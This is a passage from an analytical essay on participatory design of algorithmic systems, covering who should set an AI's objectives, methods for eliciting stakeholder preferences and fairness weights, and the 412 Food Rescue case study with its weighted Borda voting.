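John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they understood the issues better and judged more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this. An expert can judge whether a plan will achieve its aim, but her knowledge gives her no right to speak for other people's interests. She can still have great influence by persuading others. If a surgeon shows that complications rise after 6 p.m., many patients may decide they would rather wait, but she can't tell the nurses how much their evenings are worth to them.

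Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people may have more power when people all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. A hospital's choice between two ways of sterilising instruments comes close to this, so the hospital should not put it to a public vote.

Ordinary users also know things that experts don't. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) observe that audits of algorithms rely on researchers and practitioners, who can miss problems that appear only when people use the system. A nurse might point out that the last bus leaves at 7:40 p.m., which is a good reason to ask her before choosing a schedule, whether or not she has a vote.

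In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue grants that the usual objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, may not apply to the governance of AI. He argues that epistocracy would still deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. That may be a serious loss for a nation deciding how to use AI, but it seems unlikely to matter much to a hospital setting the hours of its operating theatres.

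### Whoever answers for the system

The hospital's board could decide on its own. It knows the whole budget and, unlike the 300,000 taxpayers, answers to a minister who can dismiss it if things go wrong. It would probably choose 8 p.m. to meet the waiting-time target. If an elected government set that target, the board's decision may reflect what the public wants better than a survey about one hospital would.

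A board is accountable for only some things. If the minister checks waiting times every month and never asks about the nurses, the board has a reason to shorten the wait even if that makes the nurses worse off. A defender of the board can reply that unhappy nurses are free to work elsewhere and unhappy patients are free to use another hospital.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the freedom to leave can replace a say in decisions only under certain conditions. It can do so for large, anonymous groups whose interests in the matter are simple, such as shoppers in a competitive market. Leaving a job is hard, and a resignation carries less information than a complaint. The board would learn that nurses were quitting but perhaps not that a 7 p.m. finish would have kept them. The freedom to leave is even less useful to a patient who lives 50 miles from the next hospital.

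### People missing from the list

The hospital can easily ask the 600 patients on its list. But at 60 operations a week it treats about 3,000 people a year, and most of next year's patients don't yet know they will need surgery. The comparison above weighed a year of evening shifts and a year of tax against the benefit to patients waiting today. If the hospital counts everyone it will treat in the year, the patients' total rises from 600 to about 3,000, and 8 p.m. comes out well ahead however the hospital values the £3. This fits Baum's view that the choice of whom to count can matter more than the choice to consult people at all.

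Nobody can survey next year's patients, so someone has to speak for them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and it raises the question of standing again, because someone must choose the proxy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who can't represent themselves to the trustees most likely to take proper account of their interests. They would not automatically give parents extra votes for their children, since parents have no special insight into what is politically best for children in the long run. The hospital might ask last year's patients, who remember the wait and no longer gain from shortening it.

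People who are refused a service are even easier to miss, because they may leave no record. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could bias a system that follows society's values by changing who belongs to society, and his examples include genocide. A hospital could do something much milder by accident if it tightens its referral criteria. The waiting list gets shorter, and the remaining patients will say in a survey that they are happier with the wait. CarCorp's borrowers with scores below 500 might have been missed in the same way.

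Others are affected although they never deal with the system. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) gives the example of a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from data that volunteers have shared. The insurer can protect every volunteer's privacy perfectly and still use its predictions to refuse cover to everyone likely to have the disease, including people who shared nothing. Asking only the volunteers for consent would leave out most of the people who stand to lose.

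### How far do the groups differ?

It doesn't matter much which group the designers ask if all the groups want the same thing. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether they do in the case of ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits. Volunteers and staff use its scores in many tools, including ones that help them find vandalism.

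Smith and colleagues found that stakeholder groups converged on five values. The groups thought ORES should reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, leave the final judgement to humans, support different ways of working, encourage positive engagement with diverse groups of editors, and help people trust both the algorithm and each other. This suggests that a designer who consulted only one group might have arrived at much the same list.

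However, the five values conflict. Software that removes suspect edits automatically saves work but takes the decision away from humans. A low threshold for flagging edits catches more vandalism but also flags more well-meaning newcomers. People who share all five values may still disagree about where to set that threshold. Likewise, the four groups at the hospital could agree that patients should be treated soon, nurses should get enough rest and nobody should waste public money, and still disagree about whether to choose 5 p.m. or 8 p.m.

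Wikipedia is also a favourable case because ORES's stakeholders broadly share the aim of producing a good encyclopedia. The hospital's nurses and patients have more reason to disagree, as do a lender and the applicants it rejects.

### Should the public control the objective?

Kasy thinks such conflicts are the central problem of AI. He defines AI as a system that maximises a measurable objective, and argues that controversies over its use usually arise because people disagree about the objective, not because the system failed to achieve it. In practice, the people who choose the objective are those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs. He calls these resources the "means of prediction", also the title of his 2025 book. He proposes giving everyone affected by an AI system's decisions a say over its objective.

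He doesn't accept that the technology is too complicated for this. Autor (2026), an economist who reviewed the book, notes that nobody needs to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has right of way at a crossing. The public can discuss what a system maximises, which data it uses and which choices it selects from without knowing how a neural network works.

Facebook's feed is one of Kasy's main examples. According to Autor, Kasy argues that the company's algorithms maximise engagement and profit, just as it designed them to do. The history of the angry reaction fits this only in part. Managers resisted cutting its weight, but activity on the site didn't fall once they had cut it to zero. That looks more like a mistake than a conflict of interest. CarCorp's threshold of 500 is also hard to explain as a conflict of interest, since it came from patchy data and nobody at the company had set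 out to favour applicants above it. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, another review of the book, also suggests that Kasy may understate technical matters such as whether anyone can explain a complex system's decisions.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also considers it morally short-sighted, so that it overlooks some problems and causes others, and the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

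Boston is good evidence for his argument. Its community meetings failed to bring out the objection that ended the plan. Families then pressed that objection through a petition and their city councillors. The charge of duplication is much weaker for private companies. CarCorp's borrowers had no councillor who could threaten its budget, and in 2017 no public body had a say in how many likes an angry-face reaction was worth.

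Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means, and this explains some of the disagreement between Kasy and Himmelreich. Kasy doesn't want endless meetings either, and he is dismissive of participatory design, in which a company consults people and can then overrule them. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes local AI councils and public audits. Kasy instead favours liquid democracy, in which people vote on each issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, and sortition, in which a randomly chosen panel, like a jury, studies the question and decides. A panel takes far less of the public's time than a mass consultation, which partly answers Himmelreich's complaint about resources.

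A panel still leaves open whose preferences should count. If the hospital drew 12 people at random from all four groups combined, there would be about a 97% chance that the panel included no nurse and nobody from the waiting list. Kasy wants the panel to be representative of the stakeholders, so someone would have to reserve seats for nurses and patients and decide how many each group gets. The panel's own values would also affect its decisions. Das cites Seattle's "God committee", which decided who received dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on judgements of social worth that favoured the better off.

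Himmelreich's argument is stronger for the hospital. A public board is already accountable for the finishing time, and it can consult nurses and former patients without letting them decide, as long as the minister also holds it accountable for how it treats its staff. Where a company sets the objective and the people affected can't vote it out or easily go elsewhere, Kasy has the better argument.

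## How is a preference turned into a parameter?

After the food charity has decided whose preferences count, someone must turn those preferences into a value of *w* that the software can use. A driver, for example, may worry about hungry families and also hate long trips. Researchers have several methods for converting such preferences into a number, which take different amounts of the driver's time and rely on different assumptions about how she thinks.

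### Two questions about pantries

Most methods assume that a person's choices follow a formula, called a utility model. The simplest kind is linear:

*u*(*x*) = *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x* is the list of an option's features and *w* is the list of weights the person gives them. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. With two features and weights that add up to 1, this is the charity's scoring formula. The charity chose its *w*, but the driver's is unknown, and she may never have thought about it.

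A pairwise comparison shows her two options and asks which is better. If she would send the carload to pantry B instead of pantry A, her weight on nearness must be below 0.65, the tipping point between them. It could still be anything from 0 to 0.65, so the next question should look for a lower bound. Suppose pantry C is 1 mile away in an area with 12% poverty, and pantry D is 7 miles away in an area with 20% poverty. On the charity's scales, C gets 0.9 for nearness and 0.3 for need, while D gets 0.3 and 0.5. Their utilities are

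C: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

D: 0.3*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 − 0.2*w*

C is better when 0.8*w* is larger than 0.2, which means *w* is above 0.25. If the driver picks C, her weight lies between 0.25 and 0.65. A third pair with a tipping point of 0.45 would halve that range. Ten halvings of the full range from 0 to 1 would narrow *w* to within about 0.001. More features add more weights to find, so the driver has to answer more questions.

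The linear formula assumes that a seventh mile bothers her exactly as much as a second, whatever the poverty rate. If she doesn't mind any trip under 20 minutes and refuses anything longer, no value of *w* fits her preferences. The charity could add a feature for trips over 20 minutes, but someone would have to think of it first.

### Allowing for slips

The halving method also assumes that the driver never makes a mistake. If she picks A by accident, the method permanently rules out values of *w* below 0.65.

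The Thurstone–Mosteller model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, treats each choice as partly random. The driver perceives each option's utility with an error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The probability that she picks B is then

P(B over A) = Φ((*u*(B) − *u*(A)) / (σ√2))

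σ is the typical size of the error on one option, the √2 is there because two options each have an error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the two utilities are equal, she picks B half the time. If B is far better, she almost always picks it.

Suppose σ is 0.1, and the driver has picked B over A and C over D. An analyst can work out how likely those answers would be for different values of *w*:

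| If *w* were | Chance of B over A | Chance of C over D | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 61% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 99% | 35% |

The analyst takes the value that makes her answers most likely, which is about 0.47. A weight of 0.7 is still possible, but it would mean she answered the first question by mistake. As she answers more questions, the estimate improves and a single mistake has little effect on it.

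The Bradley–Terry model works in the same way with a slightly different curve, and usually gives similar weights.

### What a choice between two options leaves out

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question two assumptions behind all such models.

Flanigan and Si doubt that people can always judge a case on its own. Suppose a driver who delivers donated food is asked which of two recipients should get a carload, and she wants poor neighbourhoods to get a proportional share of the month's food. Her answer depends on where the last nine carloads went, which the question doesn't mention. She has to pick anyway, and the model treats her choice as a view about distance and poverty. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can erase the strongest priorities of this kind, so that no set of answers would reveal them, even to an analyst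 who suspected they existed. Other such priorities do affect the answers, but the analyst may misread them and think the driver is inconsistent when she isn't.

They also doubt that people can always decide. Someone who has to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers may have no answer she would stand by. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she may not care. The usual models treat both as near-ties that she settles almost at random. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled such conflicts in other ways, such as always following their favourite priority. This made the learned weights much less accurate on some measures and slightly less on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the learner needed considerably fewer questions, because that answer revealed more than a forced choice did. Real people might also use it to skip hard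 questions, and a simulation can't show how many would.

Models that cover more than two options often also assume that a third option doesn't affect how a person compares the first two. Under this assumption, a model needs only ten utilities for ten options, even though they can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, shows how the assumption fails when academics choose papers to review. Someone who has already reviewed two similar papers is less keen on a third, and an outstanding paper makes an ordinary one look mediocre.

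### Asking for the number

The charity could ask the driver for her weights. A form might let her divide 100 points between nearness and need, or mark each as having low, medium or high importance. This takes a minute, and she can see exactly what she is claiming. The method assumes that she knows her own weights and understands the scales. The second assumption is strong, because dividing the poverty rate by 60% instead of 40% changed which pantry a given *w* favoured.

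People can also rate outcomes and have an algorithm infer the weights. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), 75 participants rated the fairness of ten sets of predictions from 1 to 7, with each set covering ten pairs of organ donors and recipients. An algorithm then used the ratings to estimate weights for several mathematical definitions of fairness. The participants didn't have to learn the definitions, but the method could only capture views that match some mixture of them. Participants may also use the scale differently, so that one person gives a 5 where another with the same view gives a 6.

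### Twenty-five shift workers

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, wanted to give scheduling software something to optimise besides the employer's costs. They tried ranking, direct scoring and pairwise comparison on the same 25 shift workers, recruited through Reddit and Facebook. The workers earned about $14 an hour on average, and 11 of them worked in fast food. Each used a web tool while a researcher watched over a video call.

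Ranking is quick and suits short lists and settled opinions. The workers first answered nine questions about each of their tasks, on topics such as stress, physical risk and independence, and then ranked the tasks. Of the eighteen who had worked as cashiers, six liked that task most and five liked it least.

There are too many possible schedules to rank, so Lee and colleagues used a longer procedure. Workers chose the features that mattered to them, such as total hours or having the same days each week, and marked how important each was. They then compared an average of 28 pairs of schedules. In a separate exercise, they compared about 34 pairs of imaginary coworkers and said which one should get a shift, based on features such as reliability, seniority and how many hours the coworker had missed out on. A statistical model close to Thurstone–Mosteller turned the choices into weights. Finally,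 each worker saw these learned weights next to the ones she had stated at the start, along with the model's ranking of five options, and chose the set of weights that represented her better.

Fifteen of the 25 participants chose the learned weights for schedules, and 21 chose them for fairness between colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that comparisons help people discover what they want. One woman at first cared most about total hours and working the same number of days each week. Afterwards she agreed with the model's ranking, which put working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last. Across the group, reliability and performance lost some weight in the fairness models, and features concerning colleagues' needs gained weight.

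The accuracy figures make this conclusion less secure. The fairness models correctly predicted 84% of the workers' held-back answers, but the schedule models predicted only 56%, when guessing would get 50% right. Most workers still preferred the learned schedule weights. Lee and colleagues note that workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure, although the tool showed both. A worker's approval is therefore weak evidence that the weights are correct, since after 28 comparisons she may accept any plausible set of numbers. The schedule models may have been inaccurate because a linear formula doesn't suit schedules. For example, a parent may be able to work late on Monday or Thursday, but not both.

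This matters because workers differed most in their schedule weights. Nearly every schedule feature was the most important one for at least one worker, whereas workers largely agreed on fairness, putting reliability first and seniority last. An employer could perhaps use a single fairness rule for everyone, but it would need a separate schedule model for each worker, and the study's schedule models fitted poorly.

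Lee and colleagues also interviewed three fast-food managers who make schedules. They asked how the managers learn about workers' preferences and what the managers consider fair, then showed them the tool and some sample schedules that took workers' models into account within limits such as opening hours. The study didn't change anyone's real shifts. Earlier interviews, with nine other workers and two other managers, suggest why such a tool might be useful. In small workplaces a manager might know that someone was a single mother and give her better shifts, but in some larger ones workers had no way to tell managers their preferences.

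### Choosing the next question

Some of those 28 comparisons probably gave the model very little new information. If the driver had picked A over B, her *w* would be above 0.65, and asking her to choose between C and D would be pointless because she would have to pick C. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next question.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tests one such method. It starts with every possible combination of weights and removes those that conflict with the person's answers, with some allowance for mistakes. It then recommends the option whose lowest possible score is highest. For the driver, with *w* between 0.25 and 0.65, A could score as low as 0.39, while B can't score below 0.61, so the method recommends B without requiring her exact *w*. It chooses each new question to raise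 the recommended option's lowest possible score as much as possible, assuming the person gives the least helpful answer.

Johnston and colleagues simulated 25 policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, using British data from spring and summer 2020. They asked paid online workers to imagine being healthcare professionals and to compare policies by results such as life-years saved and survival rates for six age groups. Each person answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, and each set of answers led to a recommended policy. Participants then chose which of their two recommended policies they preferred. The researchers had calculated the adaptive questions in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of earlier answers, so participants didn't have to wait for the next question to be computed.

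Of the 193 people whose answers the researchers kept, 155 preferred one of the two recommendations. Ninety-four chose the adaptive method's policy and 61 chose the policy based on random questions, a useful gain for the same number of questions. But the questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, or less than 19 seconds for each of its 21 questions. Each question compared two policies with 14 figures for each, so many people must have looked at only a few of the figures. More than half never used the option to say they had no preference between two policies. The comparison between the two methods still holds, since random clicking would have produced a tie, but it is doubtful that the learned weights were considered judgements about who should get a hospital bed.

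### Interviews run by a language model

All these methods depend on a list of features that someone drew up in advance. In an open conversation, the driver could mention something that isn't on the list, such as that pantry B has no freezer.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. GPT-4 could invent a concrete case and ask for a verdict, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question. People spent five minutes with it on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict their answers to new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples instead. In all, 388 people took part.

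The interviews often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or the labels. Participants reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models, so repeating the study with a current model would probably favour the interviews more.

An interview produces a transcript but no weight, though, so the driver can't check her *w* as the shift workers could check theirs. The language model can still predict what she would choose, but on questions her answers don't cover, its predictions may rely on assumptions about people like her. A charity that needs a number could ask her to confirm the model's predictions on a few dozen pairs of pantries and fit *w* to those, but this would require most of the work the interview was meant to save.

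### Comparing whole systems

Fairness between groups raises the difficulty that Flanigan and Si describe, because it concerns how a system treats everyone. A choice between two applicants can't show how large a gap between groups someone would accept. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020), Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo therefore ask people to compare two entire classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as high and low risk. The person sees each classifier's error rates for each group and says which classifier is better.

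Their formula gives every classifier a cost, and lower is better:

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

The metric has three unknowns: a set of weights for how bad each kind of error is, a set of weights for how bad each gap between groups is, and λ (lambda), which sets how much the gaps count against the errors. Hiranandani and colleagues find them in that order. They begin with classifiers that have the same error rates in every group. All the gaps are then zero, so the answers depend only on the error weights. To find the gap weights, they then fix one group's results and vary the other's so that they always know which group is worse off. Finally, they search for λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

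Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two equally large groups and only false alarms matter. Classifier X has a 15% false-alarm rate in both groups, while Y has 10% in one and 16% in the other. Y has the lower average, at 13%, but a gap of 6 points. If λ is the weight on the gap and 1 − λ the weight on the average, X's penalty is 15(1 − λ) and Y's is 13(1 − λ) + 6λ, so someone who prefers X must have a λ above 0.25. The reasoning is the same as with the pantries, but here the choice shows how much overall accuracy a person would give up for equality.

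Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and that occasional wrong answers do limited harm. Their proofs assume a mathematical "oracle" who can read a table of error rates, which real people may find much harder than choosing a pantry. They also suggest that a website could run both classifiers and treat the one with more engagement as the one its users prefer, but the history of Facebook's angry reaction is a good reason not to infer preferences from engagement in this way.

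### Judging two people at a time

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask for much simpler judgments because they think people often can't define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. A respondent reads about two people and picks one of four answers: a fair system must treat them alike, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently without restriction.

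The answers become constraints instead of weights. An algorithm looks for the most accurate model that doesn't break too many of them, and two further numbers set the limit. The first is a tolerance for each pair. Suppose a respondent thinks Ann should do at least as well as Bob, but the model gives Bob a good result 80% of the time and Ann only 50%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model breaks the constraint by 20 points. The second number caps the average of these excesses, which count for more when more respondents agree with the constraint.

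Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 people, using records from the COMPAS data. The respondents differed greatly in what they considered fair and in how far their answers conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict, so an agency could take the pairs behind those constraints back to the respondents and ask whether they really meant their answers.

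The method requires little from respondents, and their answers don't have to be consistent. But the answers cover only how two people should fare relative to each other, so a model could satisfy them by treating both people badly. Jung and colleagues intended this, and rely on the data to make the decisions accurate. Someone also has to set the tolerance and the cap, and loose enough settings would make the answers irrelevant.

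### Moving a threshold

A respondent can also adjust a parameter and watch what happens. Suppose a court's software gives 100 defendants accurate risk scores, with 20 people at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Half of the 100 will reoffend. The court flags everyone at or above some threshold:

| Threshold | Flagged | Harmless people flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 18 | 8 |
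| 70% | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 32 |

A person who moves the threshold from 50% to 70% and stops there reveals how she weighs false alarms against misses, without having to put a number on either. She accepted ten more missed reoffenders to spare ten harmless people, so she thinks a false alarm is at least as bad as a miss. She refused to miss another 14 reoffenders to spare another six harmless people, so she thinks a false alarm is at most 2.3 times as bad.

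*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes a tool of this kind from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School. Participants set risk thresholds and see how competing measures of fairness change. The researchers want to know which settings people consider fair, among those where no measure can improve without another getting worse, and whether the tool's design changes what people consider fair. It may well do so, since displaying only false-alarm rates would draw attention to ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, while displaying only calibration would make Northpointe's defence look complete. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Funded Research* lists the project among the proposals funded in spring 2026. The researchers have not yet published a sample size or findings.

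A mathematical result supports reducing fairness to thresholds. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best available trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's own aims all consist of thresholds on the predicted chance of success. These thresholds can differ between groups, so a tool that applies a single threshold to everyone would exclude many of the best trade-offs.

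Other researchers let people choose the fairness measure as well, and have found little agreement. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 members of the public chose measures and set a threshold for how much unfairness they would tolerate on each. One participant chose equal opportunity and one chose equalised odds, two of the measures that computer scientists use most. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which asks whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. No two participants set the same thresholds throughout. Participants in a similar exercise, reported in *I think this is fair* (2025), consistently set strict thresholds but also didn't agree on the values. Thresholds are also hard to compare across measures, because a low score means fair on some and unfair on others.

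Even a carefully measured trade-off may not apply to another use. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants who had to choose between fairness and accuracy generally chose the most accurate system, but not when the system was for hiring. When the choice was between fairness and security, they favoured the highest security for prisons and mortgages. A bank that has measured its customers' λ for mortgages can't assume the same value suits its recruitment software.

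### A say in the objective

In most allocation systems, people report how much they want each item, and the designer chooses the objective, which is usually to maximise the total reported value. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), point out that people may also care about the objective. Someone may want a large share and still dislike a system that leaves others with nothing, and no ranking of the items can express this. They propose asking each participant how much weight to give each of several objectives, and then maximising the total of what the participants say they value.

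Their main example is dislike of inequality. Each person's value is what she receives, minus a penalty for having less than others and a penalty, usually smaller, for having more:

value = own share − α × (how far behind) − β × (how far ahead)

Suppose two soup kitchens can split a carload of food, which the first could turn into 100 meals and the second into 80. A designer who maximises meals gives everything to the first. Suppose also that both kitchens have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.2. If the first gets everything, its value is 100 − 20 = 80 and the second's is 0 − 30 = −30, for a total of 50. If the first gets four ninths of the food and the second gets five ninths, each serves about 44 meals, neither incurs a penalty, and the total value is about 89. The new objective therefore splits the food, which produces about 11 fewer meals than giving it all to the first kitchen.

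Shirali and colleagues call those 11 meals the loss, and the rise in total value from 50 to 89 the gain. In their model, the largest possible loss grows in proportion to how much people dislike inequality and doesn't depend on the number of participants. In some cases the gain can be any number of times larger than the loss. These results are theorems, not findings from a trial. The gain can never be negative, because the new allocation is by definition the one that scores best on the participants' reported values. One participant may also lose a lot. The first kitchen goes from 100 meals to 44, and with more participants the worst such drop can grow in proportion to their number.

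Small differences in the answers can also change the outcome. In this example, all the food goes to the first kitchen if its β and the other kitchen's α add up to less than about 0.11, and the kitchens serve equal numbers of meals if the sum is any higher. The second kitchen gets nothing under the old objective, so it has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of inequality. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get honest answers about objectives, but their main analysis assumes that people truthfully report how much they value the items.

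The designer still decides which objectives people can choose from and whose values go into the total. Here only the two kitchens have a say, not the people who would have eaten the other 11 meals.

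## What happened when a food charity's stakeholders set the weights?

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, faces the pantry problem many times a day. Shops and other donors call with food about to expire, a staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer signs up through an app to drive it there. At the time of the WeBuildAI study, a dispatcher might place more than 100 donations on a busy day. According to Lee and colleagues, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but dispatchers often did what was convenient and tended to think of the organisations they had used recently.

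The charity wanted software that would save dispatchers time and distribute food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would shorten drives but leave poorer areas with less food. Lee and colleagues asked the charity's stakeholders to decide how to balance the two, and worked with them for a year.

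### The participants and the features

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted five to eight participants from each outside group. The study included six donors, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one), employees of eight recipient organisations, and all three staff members who oversaw the matching. Participants earned $10 an hour.

The features came from an earlier study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017) of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. Three of the eight features described the recipient's neighbourhood: its poverty rate, median income and how easily people there could buy fresh food. The others were travel time, the number of clients, weeks since the last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and whether the food was a common type such as bread or a rarer one such as meat.

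The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, sex or age and so invite prejudice. One of the eight recipient organisations was an animal shelter, and this sensible precaution meant that nobody could set the algorithm to favour a food pantry over it.

### Two models of the same person

In the first session, each participant spent an hour on 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients, choosing which of the two should get a donation and thinking aloud. The researchers turned the choices into weights with the Thurstone–Mosteller model and a linear formula. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to small or large ones, which a linear formula can't express. The researchers tried formulas that could, but these predicted participants' answers slightly less well, probably because there were too few answers to fit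 the extra weights.

Eight participants dropped out after the early sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. The other 15 also wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points a recipient should get for each feature. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their first model. At the end, the 15 saw graphs of both models, labelled only "X" and "Y", and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the model built from comparisons and five chose their own scores.

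Fourteen of them had answered 50 fresh comparisons as a test. On average, the comparison models predicted 83% of these answers and the handwritten scores predicted 78%. The test favours the comparison models, because the researchers had fitted them to questions of this kind and many participants had updated them last. Some comparison models did poorly. One volunteer's predicted only 56% of her answers, hardly better than guessing, while her handwritten scores predicted 80%. Still, most of the comparison models did far better than the shift workers' schedule models.

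### The method changed the answer

The same person could express different values depending on how the researchers asked. One member of the charity's staff gave the most weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. When she wrote scores, she favoured income and poverty. She liked the model based on her scores as a way to push herself beyond day-to-day operations, but she chose the one based on her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

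The director of a shelter and food pantry made the opposite choice. His comparison model predicted 90% of his answers and his handwritten scores predicted only 76%, but he kept the scores. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. He regarded some of the predicted answers as mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who judges a model by how well it predicts.

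Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules makes people think abstractly, while comparisons bring emotions and practical constraints to mind. Several participants described it that way, and one said writing scores felt "robotic". But everyone used the methods in the same order, so some of the change may have come from practice or second thoughts. In the first session, one volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing scores, he decided that size shouldn't matter, and he used the later comparisons to check whether he could stick to that. Using both methods gave him a more settled view, but the staff member ended up with two sets of weights she could defend and had to pick one.

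### The Borda rule

For each new donation, the software uses every participant's model to rank all the eligible recipients, and treats the rankings as votes. It combines them with the Borda rule, under which a voter gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*:

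| Option | Points from voter 1 | Points from voter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only first choices counted, *a* and *b* would tie. The Borda rule picks *b* because voter 1 ranks it second, while voter 2 ranks *a* last. When there are hundreds of recipients, the rule favors those that many people rank fairly high. The software showed dispatchers its top twelve recipients for each donation, and often no group's first choice was among them.

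The rule uses only the order of the options, so a slight preference for *a* over *b* cancels out a strong preference for *b* over *a*. The researchers chose it because it is simple and because some of them had proved, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), that its results are robust to errors in the predicted preferences. They needed this robustness because the models got roughly one answer in six wrong.

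Participants generally liked the rule. Five were pleased that every organisation got a score, and four called it democratic. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, and one of these said he was fine with the rule because he didn't know what else there was. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have picked it over other voting rules.

### Who got how many votes

The researchers also asked whether every group should have the same influence. All but one of the participants said that it should depend on a group's role, and the researchers averaged the shares they proposed. They then divided each group's share equally among its members:

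| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had about five times as many votes as a recipient organisation and eight times as many as a donor. If every model had counted equally, the staff would have had 13% of the votes. All 23 models vote, including those of the eight people who left early. Four of those eight were donors, so two thirds of the donors' votes come from people who never saw a graph of their own model.

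Unequal votes can change the result. Suppose voter 1 in the example works for the charity and has 15 votes, while voter 2 is a volunteer with 3. Then *a* gets 30 points, *b* gets 15 + 6 = 21, and *c* gets 3, so *a* wins. For *b* to win again, at least three volunteers would need to have voter 2's ranking.

Thirteen of the 15 participants, not just the staff, gave the staff the largest share of the votes, and even the donors put donors last or joint last. Participants reasoned that the staff understood the whole operation, whereas donors had no further part in it once the food had left the building. This gives more votes to those who know most, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject. If votes had been allocated by what each group had at stake, the recipient organisations would probably have come first.

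The vote shares mattered because the staff tended to give travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other three groups gave roughly equal weight to everything except the organisation's size. When the staff member with two models chose the one that favoured travel time, she committed 15 votes in 100 to it, whereas the shelter director's choice between his models affected only three. Dispatchers also make the final decision, and can pick any of the twelve recommended recipients or none of them. Nearly all participants welcomed this, since a dispatcher may have information the software lacks, such as who loves peaches and bakes pies with them. The stakeholders' weights therefore determined only the recommendations, which the staff could overrule.

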